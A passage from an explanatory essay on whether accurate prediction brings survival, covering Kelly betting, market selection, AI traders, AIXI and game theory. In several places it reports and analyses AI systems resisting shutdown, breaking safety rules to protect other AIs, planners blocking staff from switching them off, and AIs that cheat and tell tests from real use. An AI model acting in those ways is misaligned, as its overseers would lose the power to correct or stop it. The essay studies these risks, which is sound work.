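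Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each, making 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

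Bengio and colleagues offer the number only as an illustration. It depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, which the theorem does not make. If one predictor in a thousand had learned to underestimate harm whenever a reply sounded sympathetic, that single fault could cause all 10,000 errors, and *R* would be about one in a thousand. Averaging forecasts fails to remove shared errors for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate could collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors commonly vary, which would need to be tested experimentally.

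They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training pushes the system towards harm. This is plausible, since a training process that never uses the consequences of the system's answers cannot directly favour harmful ones. It could still favour them by accident if a feature that improves accuracy tends to come with a dangerous fault.

The formal version of consequence-invariance also has a gap. It prevents a predictor from favouring one of two mirror-image futures, but not from favouring a future that has no such counterpart. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the predictor's forecast of an upward move affects the chance of one. Consequence-invariance requires the predictor to treat up and down as mirror images. It therefore cannot pull the number towards +10 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards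 −10, but it can pull the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

Several other parts of the case are assumptions or unfinished work:

- Nobody has yet specified a complete method for labelling the data, and the whole design depends on it.
- The accuracy results hold in the limit of enough data and computing power.
- Even a perfectly honest predictor might lack the data to recognise some danger, and many answers that are safe one at a time might add up to a harmful one.
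- The predictor might hold beliefs that it cannot put into words, so that its explanations leave them out.
- The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, several predictors interacting, or agents built on top of the predictor.

Experiments could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but they could not confirm it on their own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore presents its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as a guarantee. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that would also need independent checks and operational controls. This is sensible, because the LawZero paper gives good reasons to think that this kind of training would not aim at harm, but much weaker support for any numerical estimate of the remaining risk.

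### Whether a predictor would protect itself

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a capable system would resist being switched off. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) explain why it might do so without any fear of death. Suppose a system's goal is to keep a collection of orchids alive for a year. The orchids have a 90% chance of surviving if the system keeps running and a 20% chance if someone turns it off, so preventing the shutdown would raise their chance of survival by 70 percentage points. The system therefore has a reason to protect itself as a means to another end, which is called instrumental self-preservation.

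*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically why so many different goals lead to the same behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown. For example, a system might reach one outcome if it is shut down and any of three others if it stays on. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, the top-ranked outcome requires staying on in three cases out of four. The theorem applies to systems that choose the best actions for a goal, and does not show that training will give a system a goal of this kind.

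A pure predictor that gives the best answer to each question separately has no reason to avoid being shut down. If it forecasts a 30% chance that a storm will hit, a shutdown tomorrow will not change the score for that forecast. Hubinger and colleagues call such a predictor myopic, and contrast it with one that would give worse answers now to make later predictions easier. They do not expect a myopic predictor to turn the world into a supercomputer to make better forecasts, unless it is predicting an agent that would.

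By contrast, a system that wanted to be accurate over the long run might resist a shutdown, depending on how it scored its predictions. Suppose it expects to answer 1,000 more questions with an average Brier loss of 0.1. If it wants the smallest total loss, it should welcome a shutdown, which would spare it 100 points of loss. If it wants the most points and earns one per question minus the loss, it should resist, because it would miss out on 900 points. If it wants the lowest average loss, it has a reason to look for easier questions or to make the world more predictable.

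Imitation is another possible source of self-preservation. Bengio and colleagues think that models trained on human writing may pick up human drives, including the drive to stay alive, and they cite experiments in which some leading models with unfinished tasks resisted shutdown. *AI Safety* suggests that imitation may also explain why some AIs have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, even though doing so didn't serve their users' goals. A predictor trained on raw text could behave in these ways once somebody let it act. LawZero labels the data to try to prevent this. The system is meant to explain what people say about death instead of learning to say it.

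Instrumental self-preservation can also return when someone uses a predictor to choose actions. Suppose the company that wants its rival gone has its program pursue that goal for a year, choosing from every action the predictor can evaluate. Stopping the staff from switching the program off might raise the chance of success more than any price cut. The program would then choose to stop them, even though the predictor has no goal of keeping itself or the program running.

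## Whether the best predictor is the best survivor

A program that resists shutdown may still fail to last. According to premise 3, whoever acts best survives. The claim that the best predictor is the best survivor is stronger, because it leaves out how the predictor acts. Gamblers, economists and biologists have studied exact versions of this claim, in which surviving means keeping some of one's money or leaving descendants.

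### Betting on a biased coin

The claim is closest to true in a betting game that John Kelly of Bell Labs analysed in 1956. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker pays even odds, so each dollar bet on the winning side comes back as two. In every round, a gambler divides all their wealth between heads and tails. A gambler who thinks the coin is fair splits it 50/50 and always ends the round with what they started with. One who knows the coin's bias and splits it 60/40 has 1.2 times as much after heads and 0.8 times as much after tails.

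Gains and losses multiply from round to round, so long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors. If the chance of heads is *p* and the gambler puts a share *b* of their wealth on heads, the average growth per round is

*G* = *p* log₂(2*b*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(2(1 − *b*)),

measured in bits, where one bit is one doubling. This is 1 minus the expected logarithmic loss, in bits, of a forecaster who announces *b*, so it is largest when *b* equals *p*. If two gamblers both divide their money according to their forecasts, the one with the better expected logarithmic score gets richer faster.

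The table shows what happens to gamblers who start with $1 and see a typical run of 600 heads in 1,000 rounds.

| Gambler | Split between heads and tails | Growth per round (bits) | Wealth after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds | 60/40 | 0.029 | about $556 million |
| Thinks heads has a 55% chance | 55/45 | 0.022 | about $3.4 million |
| Thinks the coin is fair | 50/50 | 0 | $1 |
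| Knows the odds but stakes too much | 70/30 | −0.004 | about 9 cents |
| Knows the odds and stakes everything on heads | 100/0 | – | nothing |

The gamblers who split their money 70/30 and 100/0 know the coin's odds as well as the one who splits it 60/40, but they end up poorer than the one who thinks the coin is fair. Someone who stakes everything on heads loses it all the first time the coin lands tails, and has a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of having any money left after ten rounds.

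Staking everything on heads gives the highest average wealth. After ten rounds the average is 6.2 times the starting amount, compared with 1.5 times for the 60/40 split, because a gambler who gets ten heads in a row has 1,024 times what they started with. A perfect forecaster trying to maximise expected money would therefore bet this way and almost certainly go broke.

Small differences in accuracy take a long time to show. The gambler who splits 60/40 has about a 30% chance of being behind the one who splits 55/45 after 100 rounds, and about a 5% chance after 1,000.

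Metaculus's head-to-head score compares AI and human forecasters in much the same way. If both teams had bet like Kelly's gambler, the bots would have lost about 18% of their wealth, relative to the professionals, on each question in the second quarter of 2025, when they scored −20. In summer 2026, when they scored −0.26, they would have lost about 0.3% per question.

### Whether markets drive out poor forecasters

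Kelly's bookmaker never changes the odds, but in a market traders bet against each other, and the price depends on who has the money. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the idea that markets select good decision-makers to the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman in the early 1950s. Friedman used it to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits, because firms that don't should eventually disappear. Alchian made the weaker claim that a firm only had to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if nobody is running hard. In 1964, Paul Cootner applied the idea to forecasters, arguing that the better ones would grow richer and their bets would move prices towards the truth. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis.

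Alchian's point about rivals also applies to forecasters. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues simulated a market on an event with a 60% chance of happening in each round. One trader put the chance at 30% and the other at 80%. When both bet as Kelly's formula recommends, the second trader, who was the better predictor, ended up with all the money, and the price settled at 80%, which was 20 percentage points too high.

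When both traders bet only 1% of the amount given by the formula, neither drove the other out. The more accurate trader held about 60% of the money on average and the less accurate one about 40%, and the average price was close to the true probability of 60%. So market prices can be more accurate when the less accurate trader survives than when the more accurate one has driven the other out.

In 1992, Blume and Easley showed that good forecasting is not enough for a trader to survive in a market. If two traders save the same fraction of their wealth, the ratio of their wealth is multiplied in each round by the ratio of the fractions they bet on the winning outcome, whatever the price. Suppose one trader knows that a coin has a 60% chance of heads but always splits their money 70/30 between heads and tails, while another thinks the chance is 55% and splits theirs 55/45. If they start with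 equal wealth and the coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, the less accurate trader ends up with about 39 million times as much. A trader who saves as much as anyone and splits their money according to the true probabilities will eventually own everything, but if nobody does this, the survivor may be someone with mistaken beliefs.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, defended the hypothesis with a model in which traders choose how much to save. He proved that traders who make accurate predictions drive out the others, provided everyone has the same discount factor, which measures how much they value future consumption relative to present consumption. The theorem also requires complete markets, in which people can buy a claim on any possible future, and total resources that stay within fixed limits.

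Suppose a trader believes that a coin has a 55% chance of heads. The trader is then certain that the share of heads will settle at 55% in the long run, so they will sell everything they would own in futures where it settles at 60% to have more in the futures they consider possible. If the true chance is 60%, they will have sold everything they would have owned in the future that actually happens. Blume and Easley add that under these conditions, unlike in their 1992 model, traders' attitudes to risk don't affect who survives.

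### When accurate traders disappear

Sandroni's result can fail if any of these assumptions is false. Suppose traders are not equally patient. For a repeated coin toss, the trader who survives is the one with the highest value of

ln *β* − *D*,

where *β* is the trader's discount factor and *D* is how much their expected logarithmic loss exceeds a perfect forecaster's. Someone who puts the chance of heads at 55% when it is really 60% has a *D* of about 0.005. If they value the next round's consumption at 96% of this round's, and a perfect forecaster values it at 95%, the extra patience is worth about 0.0105. That is twice the cost of their mistake, so the perfect forecaster spends too much and disappears.

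Incomplete markets can have the same effect. Blume and Easley showed in 2006 that if over-optimistic traders push up the price of an asset, accurate traders may sensibly buy less of it and spend more now. They save so little that the optimists eventually own everything. Real markets are incomplete because nobody can insure against every way a career, a country or a technology might turn out.

Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that the hypothesis holds if either the economy's total resources or traders' relative risk aversion stays within limits, but that it does not hold much more generally. Outside these conditions, survival depends on how traders' forecast errors compare with their attitudes to risk. Relative risk aversion measures how much traders dislike risking a given share of their wealth.

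Firms can also fail by pursuing profit too single-mindedly. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found in 1999 that a firm that maximises the expected value of payments to its owners will eventually go bankrupt. It pays out so much that it never keeps more than a certain reserve, and sooner or later a run of losses uses it up.

Accurate traders can lose out even when they make no mistakes. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) describes an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball. In each round, someone draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Skilled traders see what is in the urn before every draw, so they always know the true odds. Each unskilled trader assumes a fixed chance of red and never revises it, but there are so many of them that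 their beliefs cover every possible value.

Some unskilled trader has believed all along in whatever number the share of red settles at. If traders do not mind risk much, the unskilled ones also save more, because each expects their own belief to earn a high return. As a group, they end up with all the wealth, and it goes to those who happened to be right. The skilled traders lose out slowly. If everyone's relative risk aversion is one half, the ratio of the skilled group's wealth to the unskilled group's falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so it takes about 10,000 rounds to fall to a hundredth. Prices still become accurate, because the unskilled traders' mistakes balance out.

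An observer who looked only at who was left in this market would therefore conclude that the survivors were brilliant forecasters.

### What AI traders have earned

AI forecasters now bet real money. A developer of the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* identifies the trader as Preseen's co-founder Theo Summer. The money doubled almost 16 times, or about once every two weeks.

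Achieving this would not take extraordinary foresight. Alexander notes that an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need several hours for each. If Summer's system placed 100 independent bets a week at even odds and sized them by Kelly's formula, it would need to win only a little over 54% of them, ignoring fees. A system may gain more from a small advantage it can use thousands of times than from a large one it can use only occasionally.

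Luck could also produce such a story. If a million people each started with $35 and bet everything on a fair coin flip 16 times in a row, about 15 of them would end up with $2.3 million, and journalists would write about those 15. Luck is a much less likely explanation if Summer's gains came from thousands of separate bets. But a big gain does not require an AI or many bets. Mint's *Who is the mystery trader Kenobi?* reports that a human trader, Edwin Dorsey, made nearly $2 million on Kalshi in 2026, almost half of it on one bet about Jensen Huang's return to the chipmaker Nvidia.

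A better test is whether the same people keep winning. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) examined 13,241 accounts on Polymarket, Kalshi's main competitor, that had bet on when events would happen. It estimates that between 1.4% and 3.8% of them were skilled at timing, and that almost none were skilled at predicting whether something would happen at all. Among accounts with at least ten sets of such bets, 22.5% of those that stood out in the earlier half of the data also stood out in the later half, compared with 9% of those that had not. Some traders have lasting skill, but most winners in one period do not win in the next.

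Summer does not expect to repeat the gain, and told Alexander that the easy money on Kalshi is limited, that the AI had already taken it, and that people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. Another seven months of growth at the same rate would have produced more than $100 billion. Mint's *Why almost everyone loses—except a few sharks—on prediction markets* puts the combined trading volume of Kalshi and Polymarket in April 2026 at $24.2 billion, less than a quarter of that.

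The amount other people will bet at a mistaken price limits how much a better forecaster can earn. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found that the median Kalshi contract attracted only $8,982 in stakes from both sides combined, in data up to April 2025. The markets have grown a great deal since then, but an AI still couldn't find enough bets in a February 2026 simulation described in FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* (2026). The AI forecast 153 Kalshi markets and found 24 worth betting on, but it could place only about half of its imaginary $100,000. Its biggest disagreement with the market was over whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets that month. It put the chance at 45% when the price implied 6%, but there were only $60 worth of bets to take.

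FutureSearch later began trading with real money, and its $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi grew by 6% between June and mid-September. This is a good return, but luck could easily produce it over such a short period. FutureSearch's AI came fifth in the summer Metaculus Cup, while Preseen, whose co-founder had made far more money, finished outside the top five. A four-month tournament is too short to establish which company forecasts better, but the difference in profits clearly doesn't measure the difference in accuracy. Alexander also reports that FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market by 25%. If that lasted, it would matter more than the Kalshi return, because stock markets can absorb far larger bets.

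Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six leading AI models of early 2026 $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% of their money over 57 days. The researchers found that the models whose first bets were most often right tended to do better, and that raising the stakes at the right moments was the next most important factor. The model with the best record in the first month, an early version of Grok 4.20, was up 15.5% at one point but finished down 20%.

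The same models lost much less on Polymarket, where they could choose among all the markets, and the one that did best of the six made no trades. The Grok model won 71.4% of its settled bets there and lost 1.85% of its money, while the Chinese model GLM-4.7 won 10.5% of its settled bets and lost 0.09%. A model can win more often and still lose more money because bets priced at 90 cents usually win but earn little, while an occasional win on a 5-cent bet can earn a lot.

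People also fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of their forecasts. According to Mint, John Pederson, an out-of-work cook, turned about $2,000 into $41,000 on Kalshi, partly with a strategy he developed with the help of AI. He then lost it all by betting that a celebrity would say a particular word on television. Professional traders gain from speed as well as foresight. One places 60 trades a minute and adjusts his offers 30 times a second. Bürgi and colleagues found that traders who offer a price and wait earn more than those who accept one, so some of the profits come from patience or quick reactions, without predicting events better than others.

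Markets are also slow to drive out poor forecasters. Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, because such bets win less often than the price implies. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds these losses among Polymarket users at every level of experience. If markets quickly drove out people who make this mistake, experienced traders should be free of it.

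Preseen's other co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon. This may well happen, but each system would then bet mainly against others that forecast about as well, so it would earn less. Blume and Easley note that if prices reflect everything informed traders know, better information is no advantage. A superintelligence could make a fortune from other people's mistakes, but its own bets would gradually correct the prices that made this possible.

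### What a forecast is worth to an organism

A lineage of organisms grows by multiplication, like the gambler's wealth. Matina Donaldson-Matasci, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann used this parallel in *The Fitness Value of Information* (2010) to measure how much faster a lineage grows if its members can respond to a cue about their environment.

Suppose that 60% of years are wet, and that a plant can make seeds suited to a wet year or a dry one. Seeds in the wrong kind of year die. Without a forecast, the lineage that makes 60% wet-year seeds will outgrow all others in the long run. With a cue that reliably reveals the coming weather, the plants can make only the right kind of seed. This adds 0.97 bits of growth per year, exactly the amount of information the cue carries, and almost doubles the rate at which the plants multiply. A cue that is right 90% of the time carries about 0.51 bits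 and multiplies yearly growth by about 1.43.

In this example, the value of the cue in bits equals the information it carries, because each kind of seed survives in only one kind of year. In general, the cue's value can be less than that information but not more. Information sets a similar limit in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem on control.

Organisms can also survive unpredictable events without forecasting them. In many species of bacteria, a few cells go dormant at random. These cells usually miss a chance to multiply, but most antibiotics cannot kill them. Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler showed in 2005 that random switching can work better than sensing when the environment rarely changes, because maintaining sensors constantly uses resources. *Prochlorococcus*, an ocean bacterium that is probably the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth, has a very small genome with few genes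 for sensing and responding to change.

A lineage can hedge in this way because it has many members and can survive losing most of them. The plants with no forecast lose 40% of their seeds in a wet year and 60% in a dry one. A single machine cannot do this, but an AI system with many copies in different places could survive a disaster that none of them predicted.

### Whether selection favours true perceptions

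Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that natural selection favours useful perceptions over true ones, and so doubts that ours are accurate. He compares what we see to the icons on a computer desktop, which are useful partly because they hide the circuits.

In a simple example, animals choose between territories with one, two, three or four units of water. Two or three units are worth 10 points to an animal, while one is too little and four is a flood, so both are worth nothing. The animals can see only two colours. One species uses them to see the amount of water as truthfully as it can, with yellow for one or two units and blue for three or four. Both colours are equally likely to mean a good territory, so its choices average 5 points. Another species sees green for two or three units and red for one or four. Offered two random territories,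 it finds a good one three-quarters of the time and averages 7.5 points. It will drive out the first species even though it cannot tell one unit of water from four.

Hoffman and colleagues generalised this in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). They proved that if the payoffs are random, the chance that the useful strategy beats the truthful one approaches 100% as the number of possible perceptions grows.

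Critics object to the random payoffs because real payoffs often follow the structure of the world. Being closer to a cliff edge is more dangerous than being further away, so an animal that sees usefully will also see distance fairly truthfully. They also object that the proof considers one purpose at a time. If the animals with two colours sometimes needed a lot of water and sometimes very little, they could no longer learn what they needed from seeing green. Marlene Berke and colleagues simulated creatures with changing goals in 2022, and found that truthful perception was more likely to evolve when there were more goals. It is also odd to use evolutionary biology, which people learned by looking at the world, to argue that looking at the world does not reveal the truth. Hoffman replies that the argument depends only on the logic of selection, which applies whatever the world is really like.

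The objection about changing goals seems the strongest. It also fits the theorem by Richens and colleagues that an agent able to reach many different goals must have an accurate world model. Hoffman's argument works best for simple creatures with a fixed way of life, which need to predict only their own payoffs. A superintelligence with many goals would need to know about droughts and floods.

### Free energy and the dark room

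The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed what looks like a direct link between prediction and survival. According to his free energy principle, living things persist by keeping their sensations unsurprising. A fish stays alive by staying in water, for example, and would find the sensations of dry land very surprising. Surprise here means −ln *P*(*s*), where *P*(*s*) is the probability that the organism's model gives to its sensations *s*, so it is the logarithmic loss under another name. Since an organism cannot easily calculate this, Friston suggests that it minimises a related quantity called free energy,

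*F* = −ln *P*(*s*) + *D*,

where *D* measures how far the organism's beliefs about the causes of its sensations are from the beliefs it should have, given its model. *D* is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. An organism can reduce *F* by changing its beliefs, which is perception, or by changing what it senses, which is action.

One objection is that an animal that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, where it could predict every sensation perfectly until it starved. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on the animal's model. Evolution has given animals models in which they eat and move around, so an animal in a dark room is soon very surprised.

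Suppose a mouse predicts with 99% confidence that it will eat each day. A day without food then has a surprise of −ln 0.01 = 4.6, and a day with food only 0.01, so the mouse looks for food to reduce its surprise. Now suppose a second mouse has learned that there is never any food in its room, and correctly predicts with 99% confidence that it will not eat there. Its surprise at going without food is only 0.01, so it doesn't look for food elsewhere and starves.

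The mouse that survives does not adjust its "prediction" to the facts. It keeps expecting food and changes the world until the expectation comes true, which makes the expectation a goal. Friston's answer solves the dark room problem, but only by including steering in the model along with prediction. Later versions of the theory add that animals seek information to reduce their uncertainty, which would also get a mouse out of the room.

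The principle also explains little about who survives in competition. A rock stays in a narrow range of states for millions of years without forecasting anything. If persisting is enough to count as minimising surprise, then every survivor minimises surprise by definition, including those that predict badly.

### An ideal predictor that does not know it can die

Even perfect prediction and planning do not guarantee survival. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations. A program *n* bits long gets a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI discards the programs that contradict what it has seen, then works out which actions would bring the most reward on average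 across the remaining programs.

The method of prediction comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. Suppose a program 1,000 bits long determines the probabilities of an endless series of yes-or-no events. Over the entire series, the expected Brier loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds the loss that chance makes unavoidable by a total of at most about 347. Since the series never ends, the predictor's forecasts must eventually become almost as accurate as chance allows. No real computer could run the predictor, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish.

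AIXI's weakness is that Hutter's formula puts it outside the world it acts on, like someone playing a video game. It sends actions in and receives observations and rewards. AIXI considers only programs that a computer could run, and no computer could run AIXI, so none of those programs can contain it. Writers on AI call the result the anvil problem, because AIXI might drop an anvil on its own hardware to see what would happen.

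Suppose a robot running AIXI earns 1 point a day for sorting parcels and 5 points for each piece of copper it finds. Its own processor contains copper wire. In the robot's experience, pulling out copper has always earned 5 points, and there have always been more parcels to sort the next day, so it may take its own processor apart. The robot could learn to be careful from smaller injuries, if scratches on its case had cost it points, but it cannot learn from its own destruction because it observes nothing afterwards.

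Real AI systems need not have this blind spot. Language models have learned from human writing that software runs on computers and that computers break. Some researchers have also tried to define ideal agents that are part of their environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, includes a definition but no method for building such an agent.

AIXI may also be able to predict its own death to some degree. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter pointed out in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AIXI considers some programs that stop producing observations. They interpret the weight of those programs as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die, with death counting as zero reward from then on. Whether AIXI tries to stay alive then depends on the range of rewards its designers choose. It avoids death if rewards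 range from 0 to 1, but if the designers subtract 1 from every reward, so that they range from −1 to 0, death becomes the best possible outcome for it.

They also proved that AIXI becomes more confident of its survival the longer it lives, because it discards every program in which it should already have died. If it starts out thinking it is equally likely to be immortal or to have a 10% chance of dying each day, then after surviving 30 days it will be about 96% sure that it is immortal. If the daily risk is real, about 4% of such agents will live that long, and all of them will be just as sure that they are immortal.

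## What predicting an opponent is worth

Coins and weather behave the same way whether or not anyone forecasts them, but an opponent may act differently after learning that a forecast exists. A forecast can therefore hurt someone in a conflict even if they understand it and are free to ignore it, which can't happen in a decision without opponents.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The predictor wins a point from the opponent if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. If the predictor guesses correctly with probability *p*, its average gain per round is

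*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

A predictor that is right 60% of the time gains 0.2 points a round on average, or about 200 points in 1,000 rounds, while a perfect predictor wins every round.

The opponent can stop this by tossing the coin instead of choosing a side. The predictor is then right half the time, so 2*p* − 1 is zero, and no amount of intelligence will raise it. The opponent doesn't need to know how the predictor works. People who try to be random in their heads tend to fall into patterns, so a good predictor would beat many of them until they started tossing the coin.

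A player gives up more by randomising when the options are not equally good. Suppose a convoy can take a fast road, worth 10 to it, or a slow road, worth 6, and loses everything if an ambusher is waiting on the road it takes. If the ambusher can predict the convoy's choice, the convoy gets nothing. If the convoy picks at random, with a 3/8 chance of taking the fast road, it averages 3.75 wherever the ambusher waits. This is much less than the 10 it would get by taking the fast road with no ambusher there, but no forecaster can reduce that average.

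A superintelligence might try to predict the random choice itself. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another, for example because the other is an AI whose code is available. The paper assumes the simulation reveals even the other player's random choices. This is reasonable for a program that gets its random numbers from a formula, but not for someone tossing a real coin. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies opponents whose random choices the simulator cannot predict.

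If neither side can choose at random, the side with more computing power may predict better. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard describes a game in which one program produces a sequence and another tries to predict it. If the first program can run a copy of the predictor, it can find out the next guess and do the opposite, unless the predictor has enough computing power to simulate that too. Hibbard argues that the game becomes an arms race in computing resources, and found evidence of this in software experiments.

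In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any such game, the ability to simulate the opponent never leaves a player worse off, though it may bring no benefit. Each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result whatever the other does, and a player who can simulate the opponent can still use it.

### The paradox of omniscience

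Most real conflicts are different because both sides can lose. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose one of them is a predictor, and the other, the opponent, has these payoffs:

| | Predictor swerves | Predictor goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent swerves | 3 | 2 |
| Opponent goes straight | 4 | 1 (crash) |

The predictor's own payoffs follow the same pattern, and it chooses the best reply to its forecast. It swerves if it expects the opponent to go straight, because 2 is better than 1, and goes straight if it expects the opponent to swerve.

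Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, and the opponent knows this. If the opponent goes straight, the predictor foresees it and swerves with probability *p*, and otherwise they crash. If the opponent swerves, a correct forecast makes the predictor go straight, and a wrong one makes it swerve as well. The opponent's average payoffs are therefore

going straight: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

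swerving: 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*.

Going straight is better for the opponent whenever *p* is more than one half, which means whenever the predictor does better than chance. Against a perfect predictor, the opponent gets 4 and the predictor gets 2.

The political scientist Steven Brams named this result in "The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves", a chapter of *Superior Beings* (Brams, 2007). The book, first published in 1983, applies game theory to how a being with God's powers would fare against ordinary people. Brams found that the paradox can occur in six of the 78 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank all four outcomes.

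A crash is usually much worse than losing face. If a crash is worth −10 to each driver, going straight gives the opponent an average of 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 10. This is better than 3 − *p* only if *p* is above 13/15, or about 0.87.

| Predictor's accuracy | Opponent's average if going straight | Opponent's average if swerving | What the opponent does | Predictor's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
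| 60% | −1.6 | 2.4 | Swerves | 3.6 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 2.2 | Swerves | 3.8 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 2.1 | Goes straight | 0.8 |
| 100% | 4 | 2 | Goes straight | 2 |

The predictor scores 3 points a game less at 90% accuracy than at 80%. If it also considered the opponent's incentives, it would realise that the opponent was always going straight, ignore any forecast of a swerve and stop crashing. But it would then swerve every time and score 2 points a game, still much less than it scored at 80% accuracy.

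The threshold follows a general rule. Let *L* be what the bolder choice costs the opponent when the forecast is wrong, and *G* what it gains the opponent when the forecast is right. Being bold pays if

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

In the first version of Chicken, *L* and *G* are both 2. In the second, *L* is 13 and *G* is still 2, so the opponent needs to be much more confident that the predictor will see the danger and get out of the way.

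The paradox also requires the opponent to know that the predictor is skilled and will act on its forecast, since nobody would rely on a stranger to foresee their choice and yield. The predictor must also be unable to commit itself first. If it could lock its steering wheel while the opponent watched, the opponent would have to swerve or crash, and would swerve.

### When foresight brings about cooperation

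In other games, both sides do better when the opponent knows it is facing a good predictor. In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) find eight such games among the 57 in which no outcome is best for both players. In each, accurate predictions lead the players to an outcome that both rank first or second, though under ordinary game theory they could not sustain it.

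One of their examples is the dispute between Israel and Iran over Iran's nuclear programme. They rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), giving Iran's ranking first:

| | Israel does not attack | Israel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Iran does not develop weapons | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Iran develops weapons | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

Whatever Israel does, Iran is better off developing weapons. Israel can work this out, so it attacks, and both sides do worse than if Iran had held back and Israel had left it alone. Suppose Israel predicts Iran's choice correctly with probability *p* and attacks only if it predicts that Iran will develop weapons. Treating the rankings as payoffs, Iran gets 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* on average by holding back and 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p* by developing weapons. Iran therefore does better by holding back if Israel is right more than 75% of the time.

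Brams and Kilgour think this helps explain the 2015 agreement that opened Iran's nuclear sites to inspectors. The evidence is thin, because they chose the rankings themselves and accept that economic sanctions also mattered. The cooperation also did not last. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

In their other example, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the value of prediction depends heavily on what the predictor wants. Many analysts treat the crisis as a game of Chicken, in which case American foresight would have been a handicap. Brams and Kilgour disagree, citing Robert Kennedy's statement that if the Soviet Union did not remove its missile bases from Cuba, the United States would remove them. They rank an air strike as the best American reply to Soviet defiance. Under that ranking, the Soviet leaders did better to withdraw the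 missiles as long as American predictions were right more than half the time.

A skilled predictor encourages defiance in Chicken, where its best reply to a defiant opponent is to yield, but discourages defiance in the Cuban and Iranian games, where its best reply is to attack. A superintelligence that foresaw human resistance would therefore gain most from its foresight if it could punish people with little harm to itself. The ability to punish would have to come from something other than prediction.

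People may also do the predicting. Kovařík and colleagues imagine that Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000 savings. If the AI is honest, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If the company has told it to cheat, it takes her savings and the profit. Alice has no reason to trust the company, so she declines and nobody gains anything.

The company then shares enough of the AI's code for Alice to test it for $7,000. In the new equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), she tests five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI without testing it. The company cheats 7% of the time. Alice would always test if it cheated more often, and would stop paying for tests if it cheated less. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

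This works only if the AI can't tell a test from the real thing and the company doesn't swap the code afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the first condition may become harder to meet as AI systems grow more capable. Still, people can copy an AI and run it a thousand times, which no AI can do to a person, so the superintelligence might be the more predictable side in some conflicts.

### An agent that simulates its predictor

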